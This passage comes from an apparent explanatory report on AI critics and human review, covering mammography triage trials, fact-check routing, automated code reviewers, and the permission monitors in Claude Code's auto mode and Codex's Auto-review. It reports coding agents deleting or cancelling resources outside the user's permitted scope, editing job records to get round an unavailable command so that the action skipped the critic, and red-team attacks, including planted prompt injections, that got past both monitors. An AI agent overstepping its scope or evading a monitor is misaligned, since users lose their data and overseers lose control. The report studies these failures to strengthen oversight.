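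1. The model scores each examination from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists see every score. For scores from 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then see marks on the areas that the model finds suspicious.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Their instructions are to call back the riskiest 1% unless the alarm is obviously false.

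In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The table shows outcomes for roughly the first 40,000 examinations in the AI group, excluding 306 that the model failed to score.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
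| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The model assigned 7% of examinations to two readings, and these contained 85% of the detected cancers. In this interim report on about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at an assumed 50 readings an hour it would be about 740 hours.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. That is 12% fewer in the AI group, but the difference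 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more).

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less work, and the trial met that standard. It showed that the new procedure is unlikely to lead to many more interval cancers, but it did not establish that the procedure leads to fewer.

The higher detection rate needs careful reading for the same reason. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11. If all the extra cancers found at screening would soon have caused symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the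 extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening. Finding those early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the patient.

The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't separate the effects of the triage rule, the visible scores and the marks on the images. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the bias that visible scores create. They expected radiologists to look harder at high-risk images and to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The unchanged false alarm rate suggests the scores did not make radiologists call back too many women. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the model too heavily over time. The trial also used only one reading centre and one AI system, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

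By the marginal rule, the next examinations to cut reading time on would be those scored 1 to 7, where finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading. The trial doesn't show that leaving them unread would be safe, because a person still looked at every image and the critic's low scores removed only the second reading.

### Routing uncertain cases to people

Triage can also use a confidence threshold like those described earlier. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate, and careful human raters had supplied the correct answers.

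The critic searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The critic's confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. A majority vote of people recruited online decided the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, and the critic decided the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
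| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Critic alone | 87.7% |
| Critic, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the critic's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the critic overall, but routing the 280 uncertain sentences to them improved the result because they were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the critic on 60.5%. Both did worse on these sentences than on the full set, though the critic's accuracy fell further. The drop in human accuracy supports the earlier warning about assuming that reviewers are equally good on escalated cases.

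Routing corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong. Each additional correct verdict took roughly two hours of human work, given an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### Help that makes reviewers rely too much on the critic

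The critic can still help people review the uncertain cases they are given. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that a reviewer who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of involving a person. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Bridgers explained in a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that help may raise overall accuracy while making people less accurate whenever the AI is wrong.

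Jain and colleagues therefore split their results by whether the critic's verdict was right. They gave separate groups of raters different parts of the critic's report. The table compares each group's accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences with the accuracy of raters who had no help. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | When the critic was right | When the critic was wrong | Overall |
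| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change | Better |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

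Raters who saw the full report (evidence, reasoning and verdict) benefited the most when the critic was right, reaching 86% accuracy. They also lost the most accuracy when it was wrong, which cancelled most of the gain. Warning them that the verdict could be wrong did not prevent this.

Showing people the critic's quotations without its verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the critic was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A critic can find a relevant source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so its search may be useful even when its verdict is wrong. The opposing reports contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and may have failed simply because people ignored something so long.

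The benefit did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, counting each person's ratings separately. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full report with its confidence score made raters significantly less accurate. Routing still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because raters from previous rounds could take part in the assisted one. The evidence therefore supports routing more strongly than it supports any particular form of help.

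These results suggest showing an expert at a high-leverage point the evidence first, and the critic's verdict only after the expert has reached their own. Jain and colleagues did not test that order or use expert reviewers. A team that tries it should keep checking whether the help still improves decisions as its reviewers gain experience.

### Replacement, triage and assistance as separate questions

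A team may want a critic to replace a reviewer, decide which cases people review, or help people review them, and each use needs its own comparison.

| Use of the critic | Question | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | Can the critic do this check without a person? | Have both check the same cases, and compare recall and false alarms |
| Triage | Which cases need less human time? | Assign cases at random to the triage rule or to full review, and look for errors that each lets through |
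| Assistance | Do people review better with the critic's help? | Assign reviewers at random to work with or without help, and split the results by whether the critic was right |

Jain and colleagues' experiments show that different ways of using human review can lead to different conclusions about its value, even on the same task. The critic alone was more accurate than people, which favours replacing them, but sending the uncertain sentences to people was more accurate still. When people rated every sentence, the critic's help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the critic alone. A team that tested only assistance might wrongly conclude that human review adds nothing, because it would not have tried limiting review to the uncertain sentences.

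The result of a replacement trial also depends on which people the critic is compared with. Auto mode's critic was compared with testers who were clicking through routine prompts. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish mammography study, an AI replaced one of two radiologists. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the remaining radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in 2023 that the AI alone also performed about as well as two radiologists. That is much stronger evidence for replacement than outperforming inattentive reviewers, although it applies only to reading mammograms.

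The same study tried the AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and a high risk score sent an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore couldn't influence their first readings. In the triage trial, the radiologists saw the scores, so a low score on a dangerous case could have made them less careful. A critic that works well in one of these arrangements still needs testing in the other.

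Triage trials are slow when errors take a long time to appear. The Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A software team can learn sooner by giving a random sample of lightly reviewed changes the full review they skipped.

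## Records from automated review in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use critics on most of their own code and on the work of many customers, and both have published figures from that use. These records cover far more real work than the trials in the previous section. But they mostly show what the critics flagged and how people responded, so they provide little evidence about the errors the critics missed.

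### OpenAI's code reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a code-review critic that OpenAI trained as part of its models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Its training methods were influenced by CriticGPT, an earlier critic that handled simpler tasks and wasn't practical to deploy.

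Earlier review tools mostly read the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it can miss a change that looks correct but breaks code elsewhere that depends on it. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code to check suspected problems. This access and the dedicated training each improved the reviews, as the first section noted.

The first section gave OpenAI's formula for the net value of a comment. Writing *S* for the cost saved, *V* for the cost of verification and *F* for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth a person's time if

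P(correct) > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

If verifying a comment takes ten minutes, as in the earlier example, even a correct comment isn't worth posting when the problem it identifies would waste ten minutes or less. OpenAI gives the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The rule applies to each comment separately, so a reviewer with a good average can still post comments that waste time. If its comments are correct 60% of the time on average, some may still be only 10% likely to be correct. Dropping those saves time but lowers recall slightly.

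False alarms also lead people to stop using a tool, which the formula leaves out. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of bugs but developers read only half its comments, while another finds 60% and developers read 90% of its comments. The first leads to fixes for at most 40% of bugs and the second for at most 54%. This is why OpenAI put precision before recall. Teams can still change the balance with written instructions, which can ask for anything from only the most critical problems to as many findings as possible.

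The critic that scores code during training needs different settings from the deployed reviewer. It is free to raise more false alarms and can use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete specification. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one critic for both jobs risks failing at both. A model trained to satisfy the critic might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that annoys users. OpenAI therefore trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task and monitors how well it grades Codex's own output.

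### What developers do with the comments

At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

If 52.7% of comments were correct, they would save time on average whenever a missed bug would take more than about 23 minutes to deal with, again assuming ten minutes to verify each comment and five more for a false alarm. But 52.7% is the share of comments that led to a change, which can differ from the share that were correct. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing.

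Such figures depend heavily on definitions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on 341 public Python projects. It counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or said they had fixed the problem. By that standard, about 71% of 53,086 comments were useful. However, a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, so this doesn't mean the comments were better than those at OpenAI.

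The strongest predictor of whether someone resolved a comment was whether it included a ready-made code change, so response rates partly measure how easy a comment is to act on. The reasons for ignoring comments are mostly unknown, since fewer than 7% of the unresolved ones received any reply. In a sample of those with replies, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the author had chosen the design on purpose. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests and found that 12 of 13 review agents had an average signal ratio below 60%, which also suggests that many comments are unhelpful.

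Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third addressed the comments. The reviewer found legitimate problems, but a weaker fixing agent sometimes changed more than the comments called for and damaged correct code. Average scores did not change significantly. Code authors at OpenAI often use Codex to address comments, so the same damage could occur there.

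Anthropic reported in March 2026 that engineers had marked less than 1% of its own code reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore incorrect findings rather than take the time to mark them, so the true share could be much higher. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the reviewer, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs remain.

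The reviewer assigns more agents to large or complex changes. It reports findings on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those shorter than 50. But size is only a rough guide to risk. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

Trębacz and colleagues use the response rates to check whether OpenAI's reviewer works as well on model-written code as on human-written code. They consider 46% and 53% similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't weakening, but acknowledge that the two kinds of code differ. The gap could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people who delegate a whole change to an agent pay less attention to comments on it. Neither figure would necessarily change if Codex began to make errors that the reviewer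 couldn't detect, because both are based only on comments the reviewer made.

### Cutting the reviewer's budget

Trębacz and colleagues ran a more direct test, using bugs that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. They varied how much computation the newer reviewer could use to find them. It found a large share of the serious bugs with only a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration.

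Recall was lower on code that Codex wrote than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. A team that measures the effect of shorter reviews on human-written code may therefore underestimate the loss on agents' code, where it has the most to save. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

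The test also can't measure the new reviewer's overall recall. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs. The earlier reviewer found 60 of them, and the new reviewer finds 54 of those 60. Its recall on the test is 90%, but it may have found none of the other 40 bugs or all of them, so its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. A person needs to confirm anything the new reviewer finds outside the test set.

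### Which actions reach a critic, and which reach a person

Approving an agent's actions is harder to divide between automated critics and people than reviewing code, because the agent may have to wait for each decision. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both let most actions run without a critic, have a critic examine the rest, and involve a person only when the critic's denials leave the agent stuck. The table compares them, using Anthropic's engineering post and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

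| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without the critic | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, and actions that a user's narrow rules allow | Anything that the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| The critic reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools |
| How the critic decides | A fast filter, then reasoning about whatever the filter flags | A separate agent reasons briefly and can run read-only checks |
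| Stops for a person after | 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Auto mode's fast filter outputs only yes or no. The reasoning stage gets the same material with a different final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation. When the agent delegates work to another agent, the critic checks the handover, because the second agent would otherwise treat the instructions it receives as if they came from the user. The critic checks again when the results come back.

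In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the critic reviewed 720 and denied 7, and 3 reached the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with the critic stop for approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. They argue that frequent prompts are a security risk, because frustrated users turn off the restrictions or write rules that allow almost anything. OpenAI's documentation advises teams with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by giving the agent access to a scratch folder, instead of teaching the critic to approve more.

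In both systems, people review almost only the actions that the critic has denied. They can therefore correct false alarms, and in Codex they can authorise one retry of a denied action, though the critic must still review the retry. But if the critic approves a dangerous action, no person sees it before it runs. Human review at this point therefore doesn't improve recall, and the safety of these systems depends largely on the critic's miss rate and on which actions skip the critic.

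### The published error rates

As the first section reported, auto mode's reasoning stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. It clears about 95% of the ordinary actions that the filter flagged, but also releases about 11% of the dangerous ones. Because it can release flagged actions but can't flag new ones, adding it was bound to lower recall. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the difference between 6.6% and 17% amounts to five or six cases.

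The 52 cases come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. They leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a critic to notice. Anthropic also tuned the filter on these cases, so the 6.6% may overstate how well it works. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the critic recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Attempts to fix this by changing the critic's instructions did more harm than good.

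OpenAI measured Auto-review's false alarms on real actions that users had approved, and its recall mainly on synthetic cases.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Real out-of-sandbox actions | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or send data out. Including other attacks, such as deleting or tampering with data, lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the critic mostly allowed these other attacks because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

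The 99.1% figure measures convenience. If users approved some dangerous actions without reading them, a critic that approved the same actions would score higher. Red-team tests have also found ways past both companies' critics. Anthropic says it has since strengthened its critic, and OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was still working on a fix.

### A test with ambiguous requests

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests name one target. Others are looser, such as one that refers to "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, where some of the matching jobs belong to other people. An answer key lists the targets the agent may change. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6,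 ran in an isolated environment with auto mode on.

The agent made or attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%. It also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions.

| Actions | Out of scope | Let through | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits that skipped the critic | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the critic judged | 91 | 64 | 70% |
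| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The edits skipped the critic because auto mode allows changes to files inside the project. In the test, those files included records of jobs and stored data, and the agent sometimes edited the records when it couldn't find the usual command. Version control, Anthropic's reason for the exemption, is much weaker protection if a file controls a live system, because the damage may happen before anyone reviews the change. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), version 2.1.288 of Claude Code still exempted file operations inside the working directory.

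The exemption explains only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, since the critic also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions that it did judge. Anthropic's test used cases from ordinary work that an employee had thought were wrong, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that an out-of-scope command can look exactly like a permitted one. Ji and colleagues therefore say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

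The critic did not distinguish out-of-scope actions from acceptable ones well, even when the stakes were higher. For systems that many people share or depend on, it blocked 25% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 12% for low-risk systems. But it also blocked 35% of acceptable actions, compared with 9%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

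### Telling the critic what the user allows

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third agent, Qwen Code. It counted only actions that reached a critic. The critics missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 93% in Codex (78 of 84) and 80% in Qwen Code (28 of 35). Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of out-of-scope ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

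Yang and colleagues then examined what a critic would need to know to judge these cases correctly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. This finding is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as a mechanical application of each request's limits.

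Yang and colleagues tested whether the missing rules mattered by adding a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. They had the critics judge the same actions again, with and without that sentence.

| Agent | Misses without the rule | Misses with it | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
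| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The critics' verdicts also vary from run to run. Without the rule, Claude Code's critic missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%.

Much of AmPermBench's high miss rate therefore reflects missing information. The misses still matter, because a critic that doesn't know whose files an agent is deleting could block the deletion until someone asks. Many of them are real failures by the cautious standard in Anthropic's instructions to its own critic, which treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. One of Anthropic's examples of an action to block is cancelling a job that the agent picked because its name was similar.

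When Yang and colleagues replaced each critic with a stronger model from the same company, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the system treats a refusal as a denial. False alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Giving critics more context helped only when they knew the rule. In a common test with nine models, adding the output of the agent's tools cut misses from 9% to 2% when the request stated the scope, but left them at about 60% when it didn't. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job, so a critic needs both the ownership rule and the earlier output that names the owner.

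In auto mode, Anthropic removes tool output from what the critic reads because attackers can plant instructions there, and because including the output and the agent's messages had made the critic worse at spotting overreach. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the output might help the critic if users stated their limits, but it would still expose the critic to planted instructions. One compromise would be to give the critic only specific facts, such as a job's owner.

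Codex still missed some out-of-scope actions partly because it weighed their risk as well as whether they were authorised. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. If those judgements were right, letting the actions run may have been better than interrupting the agent. But an organisation that wants the critic to enforce permissions strictly would have to tell it that low risk doesn't excuse a lack of permission.

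One sentence from the user stating the rules helped more than any change to the critic. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. However, the sentences used here came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users may not know which limits to state until an agent crosses one.

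### Serious harm in flagged sessions

A low miss rate matters only if it leads to less harm in real use. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10:

- How severe was the harm? A reversible change to a local file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.
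- How explicitly had the user asked for the action?

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. The bias could also make auto mode's benefit look smaller than it is. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many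 there were altogether.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Cautious users may have kept manual approval for work on production systems, as Anthropic recommends. Serious harm is easier to cause there, so the comparison could favor auto mode. But if auto mode sessions were longer, each had more opportunities for harm, and the comparison would overstate auto mode's risk.

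Manual approval didn't always mean that a person saw the command. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The comparison is therefore between auto mode and manual approval as people use it. This is the right comparison for choosing a default, but it doesn't show how auto mode would compare with careful review.

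The change of default may allow a better comparison. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could grade random samples of all sessions from before and after that date and see whether harm decreased more on the plans that switched. Sampling from all sessions would remove the problem with flagging, and comparing whole plans would remove most of the problem with users choosing their own mode. The comparison period is limited because auto mode became the starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

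### Why usage records need known bad cases

The number of denials in a log doesn't show how many actions the critic should have denied. In OpenAI's snapshot, the critic approved 713 actions and denied 7. Assuming all 7 denials were right, its recall was 100% if none of the approved actions was dangerous, but only 20% if 28 of them were.

Checking a random sample of approvals helps estimate how many dangerous actions the critic missed, but the sample must be large when such actions are rare. If people carefully examined 300 random approvals and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% of approvals could still be dangerous. In the snapshot, that would be about seven actions, as many as the critic denied, so its recall could be as low as 50%. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations, so they used synthetic cases.

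A critic's measured miss rate depends largely on the choice of bad cases. Auto-review denied 90% of OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions but only 7% of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' first test. Codex's critic had moved to a newer model between the two tests, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A miss rate is therefore of little use without a description of the test cases and the information the critic had about each one.

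Past incidents provide examples of bugs that certainly mattered. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Earlier checks had missed those bugs, so the figure estimates what the new checks add, as the marginal rule requires. It may be too high, because the review agents can draw on a memory of past incidents and Clinton doesn't say whether the test excluded it. Clinton also doesn't say how many incidents there were.

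In July 2026, OpenAI described a similar use of incidents. It had paused internal use of a new long-running model after the model misbehaved, and built tests from the failures. Changes that improved the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely after OpenAI redeployed it. This supports building tests from incidents, though developers can only build them from failures that someone noticed.

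Records of later outcomes can reflect problems that review missed, even if no one has identified them. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need a later bug fix. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests and reduced downtime from faulty changes by 35% while doubling its deployments. But neither report includes a comparison group, and better coding models could have produced the same improvements without better review.

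Anthropic also deliberately creates and looks for bad cases. Clinton describes a trial period in which a person must approve each comment from a new review agent. This measures the agent's precision. Security staff also try to slip malicious changes past the agent, which measures its recall on those changes. Once the agent is in use, people review a sample of the changes it has approved, choosing risky ones more often. If Anthropic records each change's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate how many bad changes the agent approves overall, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

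## How to test whether two checks miss the same errors

Suppose a critic and a human reviewer each miss 10% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of bad outputs get past both, or 100 out of 10,000. If the reviewer misses exactly the outputs that the critic misses, 1,000 get past both and the review adds nothing. Each check's miss rate is 10% in both cases, so those rates alone don't show how many bad outputs get past both checks.

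Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of shared errors as

*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses. Independent checks have a φ of 0. With two miss rates of 10%, a φ of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an open question whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough for stacking them to give real assurance. A team can answer this question for its own checks if it has a set of known bad cases.

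### Difficulty alone makes checks miss the same cases

Two checks can share misses even if they have different developers and training data and never see each other's verdicts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why for programs that different teams write to the same specification, so that one can cover for another's faults. The same mathematics applies to checks. Let θ be the chance that a check misses a particular bad case, which is higher for harder cases. If two checks of the same kind judge that case separately, both miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all bad cases gives

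joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would expect if the two checks were independent. The second is the penalty that arises because difficulty varies from case to case. The table shows an example with two levels of difficulty.

| Bad cases | Share of all bad cases | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
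| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each check misses 10% of bad cases, and both checks miss 3.25% of them, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The overlap is larger because a case that one check misses is more likely to be hard. Hard cases make up only 10% of all bad cases but 55% of those the first check misses, so the second check misses 32.5% of the cases the first one missed.

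Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if difficulty is the same for essentially every input. When most inputs are trivial, joint failures can be far more common than they would be under independence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure. A program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, and a pair fails together on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate expected under independence.

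If the two checks work differently, a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model in which the covariance between the two checks' difficulties replaces the variance. Suppose a team pairs one of the checks above with a set of rules that misses 11% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones. The rules also miss 10% overall, but the pair misses only 0.55%, compared with the 1% expected if the two checks missed cases independently.

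A different kind of check still has to catch enough errors. One that misses 40% of both easy and hard cases is independent of the original check, because its miss rate doesn't change with difficulty. Together the two miss 4% of cases, which is more than two checks of the original kind would miss.

A second check can still be useful when its errors are correlated with those of the first. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs.

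### Running both checks on the same bad cases

The test has six steps:

1. Collect bad cases from past incidents, audits and planted errors. Avoid relying on cases that one of the checks found, since that check would appear to miss nothing.
2. Remove anything that gives the answer away, and mix in acceptable cases to measure false alarms.
3. Run every check on every case, without showing it the other checks' verdicts.
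4. For each pair of checks, count the bad cases that both caught, that only one caught and that neither caught.
5. Multiply the two miss rates, and compare the result with the share that neither caught.
6. Repeat the comparison among cases of similar difficulty, and test whether chance could explain the remaining overlap.

In step 3, the second check also sees the outputs that the first one caught, whereas in normal use it often sees only what the first one passed. If a reviewer catches 30% of the bad outputs that a critic let through, the reviewer may be poor at catching errors in general, or may catch 90% of errors but tend to miss the same ones as the critic. Only the reviewer's results on the errors that the critic caught can show which explanation is right. The reviewer should also judge each output before seeing the critic's verdict, because knowing the verdict could create or hide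 an overlap in the errors they miss.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges missed the same actions among 560 agent actions that a safety system should block. Yang removed the written descriptions of the actions because 126 of them contained a word that gave away the danger.

A team should also decide in advance what counts as a miss. One judge, GPT-5.5, recommended human review for 47 of the 560 actions. Five conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted such answers as catches or misses. The team should also record which model gave each verdict, because in 50 of 112 batches one provider supplied a different version from the one Yang requested.

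The same approach can test whether a critic shares the blind spots of the model it checks. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the critic's miss rate on that model's errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the critic misses 30% of the model's errors and 15% of the others, the ratio is 2. The two sets of errors must be about equally hard to detect, or the ratio will partly measure difficulty. Ghanem also suggests calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error, because a tool such as a static analyser may be independent of the model only for the errors it covers.

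### Phi and the effective number of votes

The correlation φ, or phi coefficient, comes directly from the four counts in step 4. If both checks catch *a* cases, only one catches *b*, only the other catches *c* and neither catches *d*, then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

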